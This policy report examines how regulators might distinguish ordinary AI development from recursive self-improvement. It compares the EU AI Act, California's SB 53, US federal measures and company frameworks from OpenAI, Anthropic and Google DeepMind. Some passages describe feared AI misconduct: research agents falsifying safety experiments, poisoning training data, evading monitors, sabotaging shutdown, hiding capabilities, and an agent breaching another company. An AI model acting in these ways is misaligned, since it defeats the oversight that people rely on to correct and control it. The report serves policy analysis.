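# Where regulation could separate ordinary AI development from recursive self-improvement

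## How AI models are built and what recursive self-improvement adds

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help make more capable AI systems, which then do the same work better. The idea dates from the 1960s and was hypothetical for most of its history. Today frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, use their own models to write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next ones. Much of this is everyday software work, but some of it may be the beginning of a feedback loop that people could find hard to follow or stop. A government that wants stricter duties for such a loop has to define where ordinary development ends. This is difficult because both kinds of work use the same tools, the same computers and often the same model.

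### From research question to release

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the work of building a model into two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, look for bugs and collect or generate data. The jobs overlap, but the division is a fair first guide to what people still do and what AI has begun to take over.

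People have the most control over the choice of research question. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that Claude is still much worse than skilled staff at choosing goals in both engineering and research. Staff decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out an experiment once someone has specified it well. In one project, the company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had picked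 the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

People next decide what kinds of data the model should learn from, and AI systems do much of the sorting. Toner and colleagues describe using a language model as a judge, to grade text that a person would once have had to grade. Developers do this on a huge scale to filter training data and mark solutions to problems. AI systems also generate data. An employee of a frontier developer told the workshop that he was using internal tools to generate around a thousand practice environments, which are simulated tasks that a future model attempts and is scored on.

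In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents. Developers measure the size of the job in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, and company leaders have to commit the chips and the money. During the run, staff largely monitor the system and fix faults. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is an attempt to list the tasks of AI research, as the US government's O*NET database does for ordinary jobs. Its list includes monitoring runs, catching faults and keeping large clusters of chips healthy. AI systems also help with this work. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude found the debugging setting responsible in about two hours, and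 the company estimates that the job would normally have taken two or three days.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Post-training turns it into one that follows instructions and works through long tasks, through further training on examples, ratings of its answers and practice tasks with automatic scores. People normally set the objectives and choose the recipe. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, highlights A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the post-training of a model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for four rounds over several weeks without human intervention. People had fixed the objective and the range of options, but the system proposed changes to the data and the recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep. It placed 8th of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard,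 scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. Partway through, it detected that its development score was reaching record highs while the external score was not improving, and it began to count such highs against a candidate.

Developers evaluate a model to find out what they have made. They choose the tests and decide which results would worry them, but AI systems do a growing share of the grading. At Anthropic, a Claude model judges whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded, and an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to the company's code before they are merged. Claude also writes most of that code, by the company's count, and human review has become a bottleneck.

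Last, company leaders decide who, if anyone, can use the model. They often approve internal use before public release. Toner and colleagues found that researchers at frontier developers often begin working with new models before the public can.

The human share of the work is shrinking across all these steps, but unevenly. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Anthropic has applied this scale to its own research. *AI is now building AI*, a September 2026 article by Raj in Business Standard, reports Anthropic's finding that Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area the company measured.

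### What counts as recursive self-improvement

The argument behind RSI comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who published it in 1965. If someone built a machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could then design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers later pointed out that the argument relies on the premise that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each increase in intelligence brings a smaller increase in design ability, the sequence may continue without exploding.

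In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the economist Tom Cunningham quotes nearly thirty publications, from Good to June 2026, and notes that most of their terms never caught on beyond the work that introduced them. "Recursive self-improvement" is one of the few that did, but writers use it to mean different things, and they disagree on points that a statute would have to settle.

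Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ on whether any AI contribution counts. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applies the term to AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research, which would include a coding assistant. An older definition is narrower. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formal notion to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, for whom self-improvement is recursive only if it increases the system's capacity to improve, as distinct from its performance on some task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that growing AI participation does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process, and that the process need not consist of one program rewriting its own code.

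Researchers use the term RSI loosely for their own systems. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, read 114 studies, 90 of which describe their own systems as RSI, and counted 26 that claim a better improvement procedure. Most of the 90 therefore claim something less, such as a better final product. A higher benchmark score does not establish the stronger claim. To test it, they propose giving an earlier and a later "improver" the same starting system and budget, then comparing what each produces.

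Writers also disagree about whether recursive self-improvement requires that people be absent. In an essay, Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its successor "fully autonomously". Scientific American, reporting on that essay, wrote of successors built "with little human input". The difference would matter in a law, because a company that keeps one person at the end of the process to approve each new model would meet the second definition but not the first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses both a "maximalist" sense, in which the AI designs its successor by itself, and a "prosaic" one, in which AI makes AI companies more productive at a compounding rate.

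Ajeya Cotra, another writer in Cunningham's collection, replaces the yes-or-no question with degrees of human absence, defined by what would happen if someone removed the people or the AI systems. AI reaches "adequacy" when it can just barely keep a field going without humans. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed up progress. Nobody can run this experiment on a working company. The far end of the range is a closed loop, in which AI systems choose, carry out and approve the work on their successors with no effective human decision.

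The remaining disagreement is about speed. In Good's account, the machines lead straight to an intelligence explosion, and a 2026 paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues, also in the collection, describes RSI as creating a feedback loop that leads to one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more careful in 2014, writing that the process "might continue long enough" to end that way. Anthropic's definition doesn't mention speed, so an AI system that built its successor unaided would satisfy it even if it took longer than a human team would have.

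A company might use models to run most of its experiments, have staff approve every important step, and see its pace of progress double and then level off. It would be practising RSI in the sense Axios used, but not in Clark's prosaic sense, because the gain has stopped compounding, or in Anthropic's, because people still direct the work. If a legislature used "recursive self-improvement" in an act without defining it, the courts would have to decide what the act covers.

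### What improves, and who checks it

The survey by Chen and colleagues offers a more orderly way to describe these systems. It places each one on two axes.

The first axis is what improves. It may be the system's behaviour in use, for instance when an agent revises its answer or rewrites the software around the model. It may be the model's underlying skill, for instance when the system generates data or rewards for its own training. It may be the evaluator, the test or judge that determines what counts as better. Or it may be the research process, for instance when AI proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and discovers new training methods.

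The second axis is how much human oversight remains in the improvement loop. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person reviews each change. In a human-on-the-loop system, the system selects improvements using an automatic signal, such as a test suite or a reward model, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its improvements without human review.

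Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended RSI, where it also changes the standard or the mechanism of improvement. The most consequential position on their grid is therefore a closed loop that rewrites its own evaluator. Nearly all the papers they collected describe bounded work with people auditing the results. This is at most mildly reassuring, because the classification relies on keyword rules and a single annotator's corrections, and the survey includes work inside frontier developers only if the companies publish it.

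The axes are useful to a rule-maker because they vary independently. A closed loop that improves a chatbot's answers overnight may deserve less attention than a supervised one that redesigns pretraining, but a rule based only on human involvement would rank the closed loop as the greater concern. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of the grid. A system that improves its outputs, then its evaluator, then its research methods appears as three separate entries, with no indication that it is one system moving towards the riskier end.

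### Automation without an explosion

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the research and engineering that goes into new AI systems. It can occur without leading to the intelligence explosion Good described, though it is easy to assume that one implies the other. Toner and colleagues found that participants in the CSET workshop often talked past each other because they expected automation to unfold in different ways.

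In the explosive scenario, AI does a growing share of the work and each improvement speeds up the next, so the productivity gain rises from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond. In the "fizzle" scenario, automation spreads just as widely, but each further advance takes so much more effort that capabilities level off early. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the balance between this speedup and the rising difficulty as a mathematical condition on the whole research system, including both people and computers.

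Another picture rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about jobs in which only some parts get faster. If AI makes the tasks that used to take a share p of the time s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. With p at 80% and s at 10, the gain is about 3.6. Even with infinitely fast AI, the gain could not exceed 5, because people would still do the remaining fifth at the old pace. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, an online forum post, similarly warns that a fivefold speed-up of research labour need not make AI progress five times faster, because labour is only one of the inputs. In the last picture from the workshop, the "expanding pie", progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

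Conversely, Epoch AI points out that, on some definitions, an intelligence explosion could start well before full automation, because partial automation would already make researchers substantially more productive. Anthropic similarly argues that if people kept only the small share of the work that involves setting directions, each person would direct far more research than before, and gains could compound with humans still in charge.

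Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence could settle in advance which picture is right. Someone who expects fast progress can treat any bottleneck as temporary, while someone who expects slow progress can treat each newly automated task as one of the easy ones. Full automation inside a company also might not change much outside it right away. Skill at writing code and running AI experiments might carry over quickly to medicine or manufacturing, or each new field might need its own data and slow trials.

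The distinction matters to regulators because there are two separate dangers. People may lose the ability to understand and control AI research as AI systems do more of it, and they have less time to react to its results as it accelerates. Either problem can occur without the other, since a company could lose control of research that moves at an ordinary pace, or have too little time to react even with attentive staff. A rule written for one danger may therefore not address the other.

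### Tiers, triggers and internal deployment

Regulators often handle uneven risk with tiers, which are classes of models, activities or companies that each carry their own legal duties. In banking law, for example, a bank whose assets pass a set figure comes under closer supervision than a small lender and takes on duties such as reporting, testing or holding more capital. That figure is the trigger, the measurable condition that moves a company, model or activity into the stricter tier. An enforcer, here the banking supervisor, checks the figures and can penalise a bank that breaks the rules. A tier does little if any of these parts is missing, because a trigger without duties only produces statistics and companies can ignore duties that no one enforces.

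Training compute has been the natural candidate for a regulatory trigger for AI models, since a developer can estimate it before a run begins. It fits RSI less well. Chen and colleagues point to an analysis of inference compute, the computing used to run a trained model, including research agents inside a developer. A company can spend heavily on such agents and use their output in the next round of training. A threshold that counts only the training run would miss the agents' work, which outsiders have few ways to see.

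This is why internal deployment matters. The term covers a developer's use of a model inside the company, including before or without public release. Most products begin to cause harm once customers have them, so rules that apply at the point of sale apply in time. But a model that helps build its successor does that work before anyone buys it. If that work gives the company an advantage, the company also has a reason to delay releasing its best model. Toner and colleagues consider it possible that AI research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few outward signs until the resulting systems begin to operate in the world. In that case, rules triggered by a model's release would apply too late.

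Wherever a legislature sets the trigger, the rule can catch too much or too little. It catches too much when it imposes strict duties on work that does not carry the risk. Developers then spend money on paperwork, small firms and universities may give up useful tools, and the enforcer has to find a few serious cases among many trivial ones. The rule catches too little when risky work stays outside it, because the trigger is set too high or because a company can rearrange its work to stay below it. For example, if the law applied only where no human approves a new model, a company could avoid it by appointing someone to approve every model without reading the results.

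The disagreement over definitions affects who the stricter rules would cover. If they applied only when AI carried out research fully autonomously, Anthropic's research as of September 2026 would have carried no extra duties, according to the company's own ratings. If they applied whenever AI contributed at all, they would cover that research, but also a graduate student who asks a chatbot to fix a training script.

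## What laws in force require when AI does AI research

As of December 2026, the two main laws in force for frontier developers are the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. Both use training compute as a trigger, and neither has a separate tier for automated AI research. California's law directly covers a developer's internal use of its models. The EU's rules go further in naming automated AI research as a source of risk, but most of their duties begin when a model goes on the market.

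### The European Union and China

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", which roughly means risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could spread across the EU market. It presumes that a model carries this risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can contest this. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaches them up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

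The Act barely addresses AI research done by AI. One recital, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, lists models "training other models" among the possible systemic risks. The Code of Practice covers the subject much more fully. Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission as one way to meet the Act's duties. Developers can decline to sign it, but they must then meet those duties by other means.

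The Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online, commits each signatory to examine four risks for every model in the class. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The chapter lists self-improvement among the possible causes, along with a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". An appendix lists the capability to automate AI research and development as a source of risk, separately from the capability to self-improve. A signatory can therefore hardly justify ignoring automated research by saying that nobody has yet built a closed loop of self-improvement.

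But being on that list does not trigger any particular duty. If agents took over most of the research at a company that had signed the Code, the company would stay in the same legal class. Stricter treatment depends on tiers that the company defines itself. For loss of control, it must define the tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. Two signatories can set different tiers, and the chapter does not require either of them to set one at a given degree of research automation.

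Before it sells a model, a signatory must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". It must also outline how the company plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. The AI Office should therefore learn if a model writes training code or grades its successor's answers. It may not learn how much of the work the model does, because the chapter doesn't require companies to measure this.

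The timing also limits what the AI Office can do with this information. A signatory must complete the full risk assessment before it places the model on the market, but it can deliver the complete Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. By then the signatory may have been using the model for months to develop its successor. Some duties start earlier. Signatories run lighter tests during development, at points they may define by inference compute as well as training compute. They commit to continue developing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable, and to protect unreleased models from theft, including theft by the model itself. After release, they must update the report if the model's use changes materially, and at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, with some exceptions.

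Commentary on the EU AI Act and the Act's own text differ on whether it covers models that never reach the market. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market, so neither the Act nor the Code covers models that a company trains and uses exclusively for its own AI research. The article calls this a crucial gap for loss of control. But a recital of the Act gives a narrower exemption, limited to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

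The Commission could argue from this that a model that designs the company's next product is essential to providing that product. The developer could reply that recitals help interpret the articles but cannot add duties to them. A court would have to decide. Until then, a cautious developer would assume that it is covered, while a less cautious one would have an argument for staying silent.

China's main binding rules on generative AI more clearly exclude internal research. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They expressly exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. The measures do not mention automated AI research, so a Chinese developer could run it on an unreleased model without having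 any obligations under them.

### California and other states

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A company becomes a frontier developer under the law when it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, or starts a training run intended to exceed that number. This threshold is ten times the EU's. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

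The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition therefore covers risks from a model that a company develops and uses itself but has not released to customers.

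California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the framework must assess catastrophic risk from the internal use of models. The statute specifically includes the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that the framework must explain how the company secures the weights of unreleased models, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

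Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A California Assembly analysis records that legislators removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements. Developers send the state confidential summaries instead.

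This is the most direct duty on internal use in any of these laws, but it concerns catastrophic risk and has little to do with automation itself. If agents carry out 90% of a company's research and the company's assessment finds no catastrophic risk, its summary can report that finding without giving the 90% figure or how fast it is rising. The state would hear about automated research through these regular summaries only if the company considered it dangerous enough to mention.

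Enforcement of SB 53 is also fairly light. Developers have 15 days to report critical safety incidents, but according to the Assembly's analysis, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The law does not require an outside audit. Developers must disclose whether third-party evaluators took part in their assessments, but they do not have to use any.

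Two other California bills, as introduced in 2025, address who would do such checks. SB 813 proposed that the state designate independent bodies to certify AI developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. These proposals could supply qualified inspectors, but they would not define what the inspectors should count as automated research.

New York and Illinois have written their own frontier AI measures, the RAISE Act and SB 315. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final thresholds match California's 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and it also relies on published safety frameworks. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline would matter for research agents, which can do a great deal of work in the twelve days between the two.

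### The federal position in the United States

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements instead. The main one is *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026.

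The order covers models based on their capability, whereas the EU and the states use compute. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that the order directs federal departments to develop a classified process for testing AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. This process will determine which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to those models 30 days before their planned release. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the signed version explicitly rules out reading this as a licensing or clearance requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise describes the order as expanding voluntary oversight without requiring licenses.

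This trigger would miss a model that is excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking. In practice, models may gain both skills together, since both draw on programming, but the order tests only for hacking. The order also counts the 30 days back from a planned release, so a developer with no plan to release a model has no date on which to offer access.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The auditor might well look at automated research, but nobody could enforce the accord in court if a company refused.

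The National Law Review identifies a further weakness in federal guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, relies on people who understand a system, test it and can intervene in time. Recursive self-improvement weakens that oversight because the current system may make the most important decisions about the next one.

Binding federal duties would have to come from pending bills. The FRONTIER Act would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The act would also require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations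 are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Because that power applies to development, it could cover research on unreleased models. Bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced development altogether, but neither has become law, according to The Standard.

The FRONTIER Act could also remove some of the state duties. As introduced in July 2026, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published an outline of a revised version that would preserve more protective state laws. She has not released the full text. California's internal-use rules remain in force unless Congress overrides them.

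Of the pending bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) deals most directly with stopping a system. It would require companies to keep the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied the order could pay up to $20 million a day.

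The bill lists incidents of the kind that people worry about in a closed loop, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding a capability from a monitor or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. It does not list AI research itself, so a model that designed a far more capable successor as its developer had instructed would not have caused an incident under the bill.

The bill also covers unreleased models poorly. It applies to a company only if the company offers third parties an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) compares these limits with the breach that prompted the bill, in which an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. The breach began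 during an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill also excludes incidents that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing".

The bill's wording leaves a regulator slightly more room than that comparison suggests. It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that attack another company are no longer in one. The definition of a covered system depends only on computing cost, so a company that qualifies through one product might also have to be able to shut down its unreleased systems. The department would also revise the definitions every year. Even so, a legislature that wanted to cover internal research would do better to write it into the text. As of late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, although its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, wanted it passed before the end of the year.

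### A model that never leaves the company

A hypothetical US company earned $2 billion last year from older AI products. It spends more than $100 million on computing to train a new model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and decides not to release it. Instead, it runs thousands of copies as research agents, which propose experiments, write the code and select the training data for the successor. Staff approve the budget and read a weekly summary.

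| Regime | Status in December 2026 | What the company owes for the unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; the Code is voluntary | Disputed: possibly nothing until a model reaches the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A framework that covers internal use, confidential risk summaries and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | From that date, framework and incident duties similar to California's |
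| China's Interim Measures | In force | Nothing, if the company offers no service to the public in mainland China |
| Executive Order 14409 and the White House Accord | In effect, but voluntary | Nothing that a court could enforce |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Pending | Nothing now; if passed, possibly a shutdown capability, depending on how the department reads the definitions |

In this example, only California imposes a clear duty today, and that duty depends on the company's revenue. If investors had funded the same research at a company with no products, its revenue would be below $500 million and the internal-use duties would not apply. The revenue test works badly here because a company that puts all its computing into building a successor model may have nothing to sell. The test is meant to protect small firms from paperwork, which is reasonable when the danger comes from products with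 many users.

If the company has signed the Code, then once it sells the successor in the EU, its Model Report must describe how it developed the successor, including the training method and data. The AI Office might not learn of the unreleased model until then, after that model's research has already gone into a product.

None of these regimes would treat the company differently if its staff had designed every experiment. California would still require an assessment of internal use, and the other regimes' requirements would depend on the same compute, revenue and release dates. Fully automating AI research would therefore not trigger new legal duties unless it led to a reportable incident or changed the company's own assessment of the risk.

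### Why laws use training compute, and what it misses

Training compute is convenient for regulators because it can be estimated in advance with simple arithmetic. Training a typical language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of text fragments in the training data. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each fragment and four more to adjust the model afterwards. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion fragments, takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is just over the EU's threshold and about an eighth of California's.

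An inspector can check the figure for a training run's computation against the hardware. Suppose a run uses 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so they would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days and 10^26 in more than nine months. Chip purchases, electricity use and cloud contracts leave records, and a company would find it hard to hide a run of that size from someone with access to them. Tests of a model's abilities are less dependable because results vary with the tester's effort, and they can't be run until the model has been trained.

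Compute has also been a fair proxy for capability, as larger runs have generally produced more capable models, but that relationship changes over time. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety chapter had assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years, and suggested raising the threshold, making it easier to contest or adding other criteria. The Kill Switch Act's threshold is set in dollars. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million would buy more operations each year, so the amount of compute needed to reach the threshold would rise even if the dollar figure stayed the same.

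The number of operations used to train a model measures only the amount of arithmetic, so it can't distinguish research directed by people from research directed by AI agents. Two companies could each train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, even if people choose the experiments and judge the results at one company and agents do both at the other.

Legislators could count more of the computing that goes into a model, and to some extent they already do. California's figure includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. A recital of the AI Act includes computing that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, so the EU's total includes part of what AI systems contribute to their successors. The Kill Switch Act refers to the computing used to develop a system, which might include the inference compute of research agents. But a larger total would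 not distinguish an agent that chooses a research direction from one that fixes a typing error, because both might use the same amount of computing.

Successful automation could even make the threshold less effective, and the better the research agents were, the sooner this would happen. If agents discovered a training method that needed a fifth of the computing, a company could use 4 × 10^25 operations to build a model as capable as one that previously took 2 × 10^26. That model would fall below California's threshold, and a company that had trained nothing larger would be outside the law's scope entirely.

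## Setting tiers by how far AI speeds up or automates research

Research agents can weaken a compute threshold by speeding up research or automating more of it. A regulator could try to measure those effects directly and give a developer stricter duties as AI speeds up the developer's progress or takes over its staff's work. The most detailed versions of this approach are frontier developers' own voluntary policies.

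### The case for measuring speed and automation

Safety work takes time, and faster research doesn't automatically shorten it. If AI progress becomes five times as fast, models will advance as much during a three-month review as they used to in fifteen months. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem "adaptation lag". It affects developers' safety staff, who have to test new protections before the next model arrives, and governments, which need to learn of a dangerous capability and prepare for it before it spreads.

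Automation is also dangerous because it replaces people who notice when a result looks wrong or a request looks improper. A company that has agents write its code and run its experiments loses many of these informal checks, even if its progress is no faster than before. According to Clymer and colleagues, agents with unintended goals in such a company could falsify safety experiments, plant bugs or slip dangerous material into the training data they generate. They could also take chips meant for experiments and use them to look for ways around their monitors.

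A trigger based on acceleration would keep working if agents discovered a cheaper way to train models, because it measures the pace of progress directly. Ordinary work would not set it off, since a company whose coding assistant saves each engineer an hour a week hardly speeds up frontier AI research.

People can also support this approach without agreeing on whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Those who expect the gains from automation to level off can accept strict duties that start when research reaches five times its old pace, because they don't expect any company to get there, while those who expect an explosion get protections before its later stages. Both groups have to trust the measurement of that pace, though, and most of the objections are about the measurement.

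### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) explains how the company handles models that could contribute to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three categories of capability, which are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each.

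Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches High for self-improvement when its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The safety-policy newsletter *AI Lab Watch* considered this level "not too high" because models below it are not frightening in this respect (*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*). OpenAI may now be close to this level or past it. In September 2026, the company reported that its agents did three days of work for every day its researchers did (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). That sounds like more than one assistant per researcher, although a day of agent work may be worth less than a day of a good engineer's work.

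This level requires only security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, before the company uses it internally on a large scale. Those safeguards may still apply to a model that is good at AI research, but only because such a model will often be good at hacking too.

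A model reaches Critical when it is capable of recursive self-improvement, which the framework equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two signs is enough:

- **Leading indicator:** a "superhuman research-scientist agent".
- **Lagging indicator:** the model causes a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. The framework's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, in just four weeks.

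At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The halt can be short. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for the first time, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws without step-by-step guidance. By then, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. It then released Astra with stronger safeguards. A Critical rating for self-improvement might likewise set a condition for the company to meet before it continues development.

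OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed either line. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision. Outside evaluators take part only if OpenAI thinks a model needs deeper testing and can find suitable evaluators.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind draw the line

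Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses a lower multiple and a stated period. Its test for dramatic acceleration is whether two years of AI progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, now happen in one. Whether Anthropic has met this 2x test depends on how progress is measured. The 2025 version of the policy used effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with gains from better algorithms. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold. Either an observed or a projected increase of that size counted. The same version had a separate threshold for automation, which a model would reach if it could do all the work of a remote entry-level researcher.

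Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported that the new version no longer commits Anthropic to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies more on published Risk Reports and a safety roadmap.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. An earlier version, which Clymer and colleagues quote, described the underlying worry as the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models".

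| Policy and level | What the company measures | Baseline and period | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help worth a mid-career research engineer for every researcher | Compared with 2024; no minimum period | OpenAI | Security controls at its High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or model generations arriving five times as fast | Compared with 2024; the faster pace must last "several months" | OpenAI | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
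| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Two years of AI progress in one | Compared with 2018–2024; one year | Anthropic | Risk Reports, with no pledge to pause if it lacks a significant lead |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Progress substantially faster because of AI | Compared with historical rates | Google DeepMind | Stronger security and an internal safety review |
| Google DeepMind, automation | All the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at similar cost | What the model can do now | Google DeepMind | Stricter security still, and an internal safety review |

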